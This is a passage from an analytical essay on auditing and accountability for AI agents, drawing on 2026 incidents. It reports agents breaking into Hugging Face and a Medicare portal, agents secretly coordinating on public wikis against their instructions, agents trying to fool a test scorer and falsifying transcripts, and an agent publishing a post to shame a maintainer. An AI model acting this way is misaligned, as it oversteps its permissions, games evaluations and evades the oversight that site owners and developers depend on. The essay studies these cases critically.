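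| The conduct complaint | Absent from the post about the affair | The agent posted it on its Wikipedia talk page |
| Who decided on the blog posts | The agent writes them and the operator reviews them | The operator told a reporter that he "might have suggested" writing about Wikipedia |

These gaps may all be unintentional. A model that starts each session with little memory could easily report days as weeks. But a reviewer who relied on the blog would get the length of the activity wrong and miss the complaint. Only Wikipedia's own pages record the complaint, and the page history shows exactly how long the activity lasted.

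### What openness gained the agent, and what it did not

The agent's admission that it was a bot did not prevent or shorten the block. If anything, the admission made the administrator's decision easier by removing any doubt that a bot was editing. tom-assistant disclosed this only after the warning, when editors had already detected it. It conceded that it should have done so at the start, so that reviewers could make better decisions.

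Earlier disclosure might have led to a request for approval, though a request to write whole articles would have conflicted with the November 2025 guideline. The agent gave different reasons for not applying. IBTimes UK reports that the agent called its decision a plausible interpretation of the rules, while Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that it disliked the slow process.

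The agent's openness helped editors, who could ask what it was doing and on whose instructions, then compare its answers with other evidence. ForkLog reports that the blocking administrator thought they had been lucky, because other operators have an interest in hiding their agents. That interest is strong if disclosed agents get the same block as hidden ones.

Accounts of the operator's instructions were fairly consistent. When asked whether the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, the agent replied that he had set a general direction and it had chosen the articles. It said he had not reviewed the edits before they went live. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, later told a reporter that he had thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably add it. Malwarebytes reports that he told it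 to contribute to articles it found interesting. These accounts are all recollections or summaries, and the prompt itself would show how much he left to the agent.

### An agent that names its operator

Jacobs confirmed his role only when he spoke to journalists. When the agent first gave a name, editors could not know whether it was right. A model can produce a wrong name by mistake, and an operator who wanted to avoid blame could tell it to give someone else's. Wikipedia also forbids editors to reveal one another's identities, and The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible when an agent does so.

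Editors tried to verify the name. According to tom-assistant, one asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and the agent declined to identify them. The editor also e-mailed the account to ask whether Bryan was there, and the agent did not answer. A reply would have proved little, because the agent could have written it.

The bot approval process avoids much of this difficulty. A bot's operator uses his own Wikipedia account to request approval, and that account has a history and a reputation that he would not want to lose. Editors may never learn his legal name, but they know whom to ask about a bad edit and which account to block if he ignores them. The volunteer could do the same for his bridge agent by naming his own account on the agent's user page and confirming the link from that account. Without the confirmation, anyone could set up an agent and name him as its operator.

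### HermeneuticMind and Grokipedia

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on an administrators' noticeboard. The Wikipedian describes machine-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and the use of residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic from a site by routing it through home internet connections. The account stopped editing, and administrators blocked it.

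HermeneuticMind disclosed nothing, so the only evidence that it was an agent is its behaviour, and a person pasting text from a chatbot could leave much the same history. Editors could undo the edits and block the account without knowing which it was, but they could not learn what instruction led to the edits or whether the same operator had other accounts. One editor quoted by the newsletter thought that, in practice, an agent and a person pretending to be one call for the same response. This seems right for the decision to block, but less so for the search for related accounts, since an agent may be running many at once.

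Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in 2025, gets its content from Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. People can suggest changes, but Grok decides which to accept. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok now also submits more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people. On these figures, Grok both proposed and approved about three in four of the accepted changes, with no human review.

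Outsiders can read Grok's suggestions on the site, along with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. In one apparent case of editorial restraint, Grok proposed adding a politician's refusal of a television interview to her article, then rejected the proposal because it would give too much weight to a minor personal conflict. But the lower acceptance rate for Grok's own suggestions does not show that the review is independent, because the same model may repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. On 31 January, Grok suggested stating in Musk's article that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the batch released the day before mentioned him several times. A reviewer relying on the same outdated information would miss the error.

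For the bridge edit, an "approver" field that named only the model that proposed the change would be little better than "none".

### Disclosure rules in software projects

Software projects have chosen quite different rules. The table compares three as they stood in early 2026.

| Project | May contributors use AI tools? | What must they disclose? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system | Yes | An `Assisted-by:` line with the tool and model version | The person who adds the `Signed-off-by:` line |
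| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Yes, if a person reviews the output before asking others to | That a substantial part of the change is generated | The contributor, whom the policy treats as the author |
| Gentoo, a Linux distribution | No, since April 2024 | Nothing, because the ban is general | The contributor, as for any other change |

The kernel's rule separates information about tools from responsibility for the code. A contributor adds `Signed-off-by:` to certify that he has the right to submit the code, and the kernel's documentation forbids agents to add this line. The `Assisted-by:` line is for tracking AI tools' role in development. Neither line includes the prompt or the session, so they contain less than the audit log XBR asks for in its policy. They also depend on contributors' honesty, since code from an undisclosed agent looks the same in Git as any other code.

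LLVM's policy goes further and bars agents from acting in the project's public spaces without a person's approval. An agent that opened pull requests on its own would break the policy even if it labelled every one.

### The matplotlib pull request

A pull request from an AI agent led to a dispute in February 2026. The agent, using the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, a step he considered routine. In his blog post "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", he explained that the project had been receiving a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, so it required a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it.

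The agent then researched Shambaugh's contributions and published a post that accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy. The agent argued that he should have judged the code and not its author. Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. Malwarebytes notes that the agent later apologised.

The exchange was easy to reconstruct because the pull request, Shambaugh's reason for closing it and the agent's reply were all public on GitHub. The record did not show who was running the agent or whether anyone had told it to write the post. The operator later contacted Shambaugh but remained anonymous. An apology from the agent could not make up for this, because nobody had promised to prevent a repeat.

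The case also influenced TomWikiAssist's operator or his agent. The repository for Tom's blog cites "The Crabby-Rathbun Incident", named after the GitHub account involved, as a reason for the waiting period before posts. The waiting period did not apply to Wikipedia's talk page, so it did not prevent complaints there.

### How much can reviewers read?

Agents can increase the number of contributions much faster than a project can find reviewers. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm where pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. If total review time had stayed the same, the average pull request could have received only 48 per cent as much as before. This calculation ignores the size of pull requests, and many small ones may be easier to review than a few large ones. A firm can at least assign more staff to review, while matplotlib and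 Wikipedia depend on volunteers.

The same arithmetic applies to the bridge agent. If it makes 40 edits an hour and carefully comparing each edit with its source takes three minutes, an hour of its work takes two hours to review. Lebleu made a similar point to Adair about agents that can edit around the clock. IBTimes UK reports that she also told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that invented references have become rarer, while citations that do not support the text are "extremely commonplace". Reviewers have to read each source to catch these unsupportive citations.

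Text added by a model can also make a contribution slower to review. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Armin Ronacher on bug reports for Pi, a software project. Each report began with a real problem that somebody had observed, but a model had reworded it and added confident guesses about the cause. Ronacher asked people to submit only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error or log.

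### Judging the contribution or the process

One position is that reviewers should judge only the contribution. If the bridge opened in 1889, readers benefit from the correction whoever made it. Rules about process are also hard to enforce, because reviewers can seldom prove that a model wrote a text and will sometimes accuse innocent people. Dishonest contributors can also omit the disclosure. Jacobs held a similar position. He called the block an overreaction, according to Gizmodo, and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent.

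The other position is that reviewers need to know how a contribution was made and who is responsible for it. Reviewers rarely check everything, so they use what they know about a contributor to decide where to look. If one of the bridge agent's edits proves wrong, reviewers who know that an agent made it have reason to check the other thirty-nine from that hour. The person responsible can also stop the agent, correct the instruction and help repair the damage. Barkeep49, a Wikipedia editor whom Adair interviewed, adds that Wikipedians value an encyclopedia written by people, an objection that applies even to accurate edits by an agent.

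The first position works best for a single contribution that is easy to check. A reviewer who can see the old date, the new date and the supporting passage may not need to know what wrote the edit. It works poorly for a continuing stream of edits, because accepting one edit is not enough to decide whether the agent should make the next thousand. That decision depends on the process, and on whether somebody will intervene when the process goes wrong.

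Wiki Education, an organisation that brings university students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, combines the two. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that staff run participants' text through Pangram but treat a positive result only as a reason to look more closely, because flagged text is more likely to make claims that its sources do not support. Staff remove flagged text from articles and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source passage that supports it. If the participant can do this, staff let the text return.

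This procedure spares people who write like a chatbot, as long as they can produce their sources. It is more lenient than a literal reading of the March guideline, since accurate text could pass even if a model wrote it. The procedure works because Wiki Education knows its participants and can write to them. TomWikiAssist might have been able to supply the passages too, but when it stopped replying, Wikipedia's editors had no agreed person to ask.

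## What could outsiders reconstruct after the agent incidents of 2026?

Wikipedia's editors could question TomWikiAssist on its talk page, but in two larger incidents of 2026, investigators at first had nobody to question and had to work from the traces the agents left. One incident took place on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki, and outsiders investigated it using public data. The other was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had different records of it.

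### Thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on a timed task that required looking up facts on the web. Each had a series of questions, usually five, and many had the same ones. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for a later one. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results.

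Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, one warned the others that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Posting stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

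The moderator could see the posts and treated them as spam. The researchers found them in late August, three months after the first ones appeared, because they had started looking for agents after the Hugging Face attack. According to Willison, they asked an AI model to suggest kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, then checked each kind with a script.

### Whose agents were they?

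Von Arx and colleagues attribute the posts to agents that OpenAI was running internally, based on several kinds of evidence, none of which is proof on its own.

| Evidence | Why it points to OpenAI | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Account names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents seem to be identifying themselves | Anyone can choose a name, and a model can be wrong about who runs it |
| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | OpenAI runs many of its models on Azure | So do other Azure customers |
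| Within minutes of an edit, ChatGPT's page-fetching tool had usually requested the same page | Hardly anyone else would want a new page on a dormant wiki | The tool also serves OpenAI's customers |
| From 21 June, 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki, and posting stopped the next day | Staff seem to have found the activity and ended it | They could have been investigating a customer's agents |
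| More than 3,700 account names over six weeks, on tasks that the researchers could not find in public | An outsider would have had to spend a lot of money | A large customer could have done so |

The researchers said around half of the names refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises a Reuters report. They also attributed 42 more addresses to OpenAI employees because the browsing looked similar, which is weaker evidence than a registered address.

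The items are stronger together because each has a different weakness. An impostor could choose the names, rent the machines and send the fetching tool to the right pages, but could not easily browse the wiki from addresses registered to OpenAI. A customer is harder to rule out, and Von Arx and colleagues acknowledge that one could have run OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI's staff might then have visited the wiki and cut that customer off, which would explain the first four rows of the table.

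As evidence that OpenAI ran the models itself, rather than an outside customer, the researchers point to the scale of the activity and to attacks that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked. The evidence that the models were OpenAI's seems very strong. The evidence that OpenAI also ran them is good, but depends more on judgments about what a customer could afford and would be allowed to do.

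Outsiders had the most useful evidence by luck, because the site publishes its visitors' network addresses. On Wikipedia, they would have seen the account names and edits but not the visits from OpenAI.

OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been able to review. According to Outlook Business, it nevertheless said that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and, citing its own analysis, disputed that the activity was hacking. These two claims imply that OpenAI knew something about the agents, but neither includes the number of agents or specifies whether they were in training or being tested. In the Reuters passages that Willison quotes, unnamed sources say that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks.

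### What deletion erased, and what the data still revealed

The researchers could use edit histories to restore most of the pages the moderator deleted, but a few are permanently lost. DseWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, and Fractal, another site the agents used, keeps those of more than 100.

That loss is probably small, but it isn't random, because the bare answers the agents were looking for from one another fall below the limit. If two agents had been checking the opening date of a bridge, for example, one could have posted "Mill Bridge: 1889", which has 17 characters.

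The account names also contain false dates. OpenAI had apparently told each agent a different, randomly chosen date, and many agents put it in their names. The name "OAIResearchMar26" refers to March, two months before the first post on DseWiki. A reviewer who dated the posts from the names would get the order of events wrong, so the researchers needed the times recorded by the wiki's server. Counting the names would not give the number of agents either, since one agent could use several names.

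The researchers had no access to the agents' chains of thought, which they say would probably provide much more evidence about motives and strategy. They also could not determine whether the task was part of training. It is unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training might have rewarded runs that used it, so that later agents started with some knowledge of where to look, but he presents this as a question for OpenAI.

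Von Arx and colleagues published their data after removing the personal information they could find. Willison converted it into a searchable 68-megabyte database, which readers can also question through an AI agent. Volunteers then found more sites. The first new results came within a few hours of the report's release, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), which names Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher. The published account names, distinctive phrases and lists of links would have been useful search terms.

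By 9 September, 12 more websites had been found, according to Fortune (2026). Slade Byrd told the magazine that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. The agents had therefore been active for longer than the researchers had first found.

The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own systems. It found edits by agents, almost all of them in testing areas, and a few changes, which it considers potentially malicious, to the settings of a citation tool. It also found millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. It found no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate.

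The Foundation had private server records for its sites that the DseWiki researchers would not have had. Even so, it writes only that it believes the agents were OpenAI's, and it expresses concern about how much effort attribution took. An agent identifier like the one Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have made most of this work unnecessary, provided the agents had kept it on. The Foundation now similarly asks AI companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

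### The intrusion at Hugging Face, from the victim's side

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. From its log of more than 17,000 events, the company could work out their order and which credentials the intruder had touched, but not who ran the agents. It considered that the agents might have run on a commercially hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model.

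On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Hugging Face had been right that the agents seemed to be running in software built for security research.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence, its records of the agents, but did not know what the agents had done to Hugging Face. The timeline by Von Arx and colleagues includes a security alert at OpenAI before the attack. Staff traced the alert to evaluations and decided not to stop them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when, after an internal investigation, it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them.

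Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. These came from the agents' logs rather than the company's own. The agents had taken over someone else's machine and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. It then matched the entries with its own platform's logs, much as a wiki editor might match an agent's log with the page history.

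This reconstruction has gaps that the total does not show. Hugging Face deciphered most of the encrypted material and retrieved only some of the agents' logs. Its first disclosure referred to the "full attacker action log", but it later described its timeline, more carefully, as covering only the actions it could recover. It could not calculate Nian and colleagues' action coverage rate because it did not know how many actions there had been. OpenAI could estimate how many are missing by matching the 17,600 actions with its own transcripts.

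### Six days inside OpenAI

Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated the same incident from OpenAI's side. Their August report, which METR published, differs from Hugging Face's account in several ways.

| Question | Hugging Face, July | METR and Redwood, August |
|---|---|---|
| What were the records? | About 17,600 recovered actions and the company's own logs | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
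| Who acted? | "The agent", running on many short-lived machines | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| When did it start? | 9 July | First message on 8 July; attack on Hugging Face under way on 11 July |
| What was the aim? | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked |

The different starting dates reflect different definitions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 3,779 of the recovered actions date from 9 July, when the agents were still preparing their base outside Hugging Face. So about a fifth of the 17,600 "attacker actions" came before the agents began exploring the company's systems.

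The disagreement about the agents' aim is more instructive. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal solutions to the test, which was reasonable because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to it. Both accounts agree that the agents wanted to cheat. But METR could read what the agents had written before they acted. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. They wanted to find out how runs were scored so that they could make a false solution look genuine.

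A chain of thought can leave out what drove an action, so it isn't conclusive by itself. But the agents' messages to each other support the same explanation, and hundreds of agents had spent days on related projects before they turned to Hugging Face. METR's account therefore seems better than the simpler story, which someone with only the list of actions would have had little reason to doubt.

The investigators' access was unusual but limited. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, so they returned for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for two more days and gave them a broader set of transcripts. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have based their conclusions on a smaller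 selection of data that they did not yet fully understand.

The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and until the third visit the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects rather than an agent's name. The agent that used this name most had assigned work to hundreds of others, which made it one of the main figures in the incident.

Once they knew the coordinator's name, they could trace some chains of responsibility between agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work directly or indirectly from that coordinator. The sample is small, so this gives only a rough estimate, and the true share could plausibly be from about 17 to 48 per cent. Hugging Face's list of actions, however, could not have supported any estimate.

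METR also lists the limits of the investigators' evidence. Their data missed a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. They had to reconstruct message times and did not know why many runs had ended early on 12 July. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts.

The agreement with OpenAI imposed other limits by letting the company redact any non-public information. OpenAI withheld some figures, including details of transcript length. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether any important information was missing without explanation, and they said none was. The public can't check this statement, but it is more credible than OpenAI's own assurance because the investigators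 had seen the originals.

The investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected some judgments about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for the disclosure, but a reader cannot tell which passages the concern affected.

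OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It chose the dates 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators mostly studied the last week of that period. The main activity on DseWiki had stopped on 22 June, so the dates, whatever the reason for them, left out almost all of it. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary, accuses OpenAI of excluding the wiki from the investigation. The investigators could identify missing transcripts because they knew which runs they were studying, but they had no similar way to notice a separate incident that nobody had told them about.

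### How long does the reading take?

Reading the 17,600 recovered actions at one a minute would take 293 hours, or about twelve days without a break. The table applies the same rate to the other records and also shows how long it would take a person who reads eight hours a day.

| Record | Items | Without a break | At eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered actions at Hugging Face | 17,600 | 12.2 days | 37 working days |
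| The same actions in clusters | 6,280 | 4.4 days | 13 working days |
| Agents' posts on DseWiki and other sites | 18,000 | 12.5 days | 38 working days |
| Messages and files in the METR investigation | 70,000 | 48.6 days | 146 working days |

A failed command takes less than a minute to review, but an encrypted one takes much longer. Clustering the actions saves almost two-thirds of the time, but only if a person or program has grouped them sensibly. Otherwise, the reader may skip the one action in a cluster that matters.

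The agents' actions were also spread unevenly over time. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, according to noze. One person reading nonstop would need more than five days to get through them, and the intrusion would have ended by then. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and led nowhere. That doesn't shorten the task much, because a reviewer has to read an action to learn that it failed, and a failed attempt may explain the successful one after it.

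Hugging Face gave its log to AI agents to analyze. By the company's own estimate, the agents did in hours what would usually take days, including separating real damage from decoy activity. Even so, the company did not complete its full timeline until two weeks after the intrusion ended.

The company first submitted the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Investigators may be unable to use the strongest models on the records where they need them most, unless they have made arrangements in advance.

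The METR investigators faced a larger task because each of their 1,300 transcripts was extremely long. If all three had read for ten hours on each of their six days at OpenAI, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript. They delegated heavily to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models). That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments. A volunteer-run wiki could not spend that much on an inquiry, and a developer would not usually give it the credits.

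The program that sorted messages by topic was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. This was sensible, but they could do it only because they had noticed the problem.

Reviewers can limit such errors by checking a random sample. Suppose an AI agent has read the 17,600 actions and judged nearly all of them harmless. A person then reads 300 of those, which takes five hours at one a minute, and finds no mistakes. She can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent was wrong about fewer than one in a hundred. That could still leave up to 176 harmful actions undetected, and even one could matter. Sampling therefore works well for a claim such as "most of the activity was about the scorer", but checking that "the agents never touched customer records" requires a search aimed at those records.

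A search like this could find the entries in the bridge agent's log that have no approver or no source, and the wiki's editors could review those first.

### Can the text itself identify its author?

Investigators with transcripts know which agent wrote what. On DseWiki, the researchers had only the names the agents had chosen for themselves, and without those they would have had to work from the text alone. Nian and colleagues' method for this situation, implicit execution tracing, relies on the faint statistical signals in each agent's word choice described earlier. It became far less accurate when the testers removed all the agents' identifiers.

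A simplified example shows why detecting such signals takes a lot of text. Suppose a secret key marks half of all words as preferred for one agent, and the agent chooses preferred words 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. In a 20-word message, the agent would use about 12 preferred words and any other writer about 10, a difference that chance alone often produces. In 1,000 words, the agent would use about 600 and another writer about 500. Chance typically changes the count by only about 16 in a text of that length, so the signal would be unmistakable.

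More agents make the problem harder. The tests involved four to six agents, whereas about 1,200 used the message board in July. If a test for each agent's signal gave a false match 2 per cent of the time, a single message would match about 24 wrong agents. Many messages on that board were also strings of codes and abbreviations, which left an agent little freedom to choose its words.

The DseWiki researchers mainly needed to know whose models had written the posts, not which agent had written each one, and the method might do better on this simpler question. A signal shared by all of a developer's agents could in principle answer it, because the thousands of edits could be tested together. But the signal would have to be in the models' output before the incident, and somebody outside the company would need the key or a trusted way to have the text checked. Nobody outside OpenAI had either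 for the DseWiki posts.

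## When does a log lead to accountability?

OpenAI's transcripts could presumably have shown who ran the agents on DseWiki, but the researchers could not make the company produce them. A log leads to accountability only if someone is entitled to question the people behind the agent and can act on the answers.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

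Those consequences must be possible but need not follow in every case. Bovens argues that without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum can also impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

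An AI agent fits the role of actor poorly because, although it can produce an explanation, a fine or a ban matters only to the people responsible for the agent. The actor is therefore the operator or the developer, and their conduct includes how they instructed and supervised the agent and what they did when they learned of a mistake. The table applies Bovens's seven elements to the bridge edit.

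| Element | What the agent's log supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between actor and forum | The operator's name, if the log has a field for it | A forum, such as the wiki's administrators |
| An obligation | Nothing | A rule, a contract or a law |
| Explanation and justification | The instruction, the agent's rationale and the source | The volunteer's reasons for letting the agent edit unsupervised |
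| The actor's conduct | What the agent did, and any recorded approval | What the volunteer knew and did outside the run |
| Questions | Details to ask about, and a check on the answers | Somebody who has to reply |
| Judgement | Evidence | A standard, such as "no edit without prior approval" |
| Possible consequences | Nothing | The power to block, fine or sue |

### Eighty-three days before the agency heard

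The Australian Medicare case shows how important the last column is. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the break-in.

Most of the dates below come from government e-mails and text messages summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

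| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reads public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
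| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's records made the discovery possible. The company found the incident when it later reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could then tell the agency that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Agency staff went through their own logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what the e-mail described.

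The agency had held a second record all along, but nobody had a reason to search it for an intruder. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might not have come to light without the company's e-mail. Until the e-mail arrived, the agency had gained nothing from the log. The vulnerability stayed open, and Australian officials could not ask about a breach they did not know about.

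Kwon began his testimony to a parliamentary committee on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He admitted that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it was better to give partial information.

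That explanation concerns the conduct of OpenAI's staff during the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September. Even a perfect log of the agent's run would not record that conduct. To judge the delay, a forum needs internal messages, meeting notes and testimony.

By October, the case had most of Bovens's elements. An executive answered questions, the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and the company suffered bad publicity. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of a news report, says that OpenAI broke no current law and is not expected to face formal consequences. It also says that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that no crime took place.

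The obligation was weak too, since OpenAI chose to send its e-mail. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that such notices were at their discretion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The Australian government was not eager to publish everything either. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to make nothing public without mutual agreement. A government review later produced 18 recommendations, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the review's findings remain unpublished. The public has the detailed timeline because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents. A government that questions a company about its agents may therefore need scrutiny too.

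The government accepted all the recommendations on 10 November and plans legislation for 2027. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". If the deadline runs from the day a company learns of an incident, mandatory reporting could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54 before them. Shortening those 54 days would also require a duty to examine logs promptly.

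### Is auditability necessary, and is it enough?

Nian and colleagues claim that accountability requires auditability. They base this on a formal account in which an auditor must determine compliance and responsibility from the record alone. Bovens's definition is less strict about where the evidence comes from. The Australian committee based its judgement about the delay on an admission, which would have counted regardless of what the agent's log contained.

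A forum can also hold an operator responsible for results without reconstructing how they came about. Suppose the wiki requires every operator to repair any wrong date his agent introduces, whatever the cause. The administrators could question the volunteer about the bridge edit, judge it and block him using only the page history and proof that the agent was his. They could also require operators to keep logs and treat a missing log as a breach in itself.

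Such a rule is crude because it treats a careless instruction and a mistaken source the same way, and it still requires evidence of whose agent made the edit. But if a wiki can hold operators accountable this way, the claim is too strong for accountability in general. Dividing blame fairly does require a fuller record.

The converse, that an auditable system is accountable, is more clearly false. Nian and colleagues claim only that auditability makes accountability achievable. By 12 August, OpenAI had reconstructed enough of the breach to document it, but for the next 29 days no outside forum knew there was anything to judge. Longer log entries or stronger signatures would not have changed that.

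The definition of auditability requires a system to expose evidence as well as preserve it, so one could argue that this system was not really auditable. But none of the seven metrics in the formal test measures who can see the record, so a company could score perfectly on all of them with a log that only its own staff may open.

### Why seeing the record may change nothing

Publication may not solve this problem. In *Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article about algorithmic systems, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the idea that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to agents' logs.

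One limit of transparency is power, because publishing evidence of misconduct can shame those responsible only if they are vulnerable to exposure. If nothing happens afterwards, the public may become more cynical. Transparency also puts the burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and work out what to do. For example, a wiki editor with a full transcript of the bridge edit still has to spend an evening reading it.

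Organisations can also hide a document by releasing it with too many others. Even without that intent, there may be more material than a reader can review. Information Age reports that, in the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. One day of that work costs more than the $400,000 in credits that METR's investigators used in their whole inquiry.

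Ananny and Crawford also distinguish seeing a system from understanding it, since engineers with complete access sometimes cannot explain why their system behaves as it does. They recommend examining how people, institutions and software interact across a system, as well as looking inside it. For the bridge edit, the agent's log might draw attention to the model when the problem was a careless instruction or a wiki that let an unapproved account make forty edits an hour.

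The best reply is to accept much of this. Ananny and Crawford criticize the belief that seeing inside a system is enough to hold it to account, but they allow that access to its code may be necessary. Bovens similarly calls open government a prerequisite for accountability but not a form of it, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. An action log is also easier to interpret than a model's internal workings. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to understand a neural network to see that an agent opened a file it had no permission to open.

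The Medicare case also supports keeping records. Australia had a parliament, a police force and a cybersecurity agency, but for 83 days it could use none of them against the breach because it did not know about it. Accountability requires both information and the power to act on it. This answers the objection about understanding fairly well, but the problems of volume and unequal power remain, and they call for a forum with staff, expertise and legal authority.

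### Who has to keep logs under EU law?

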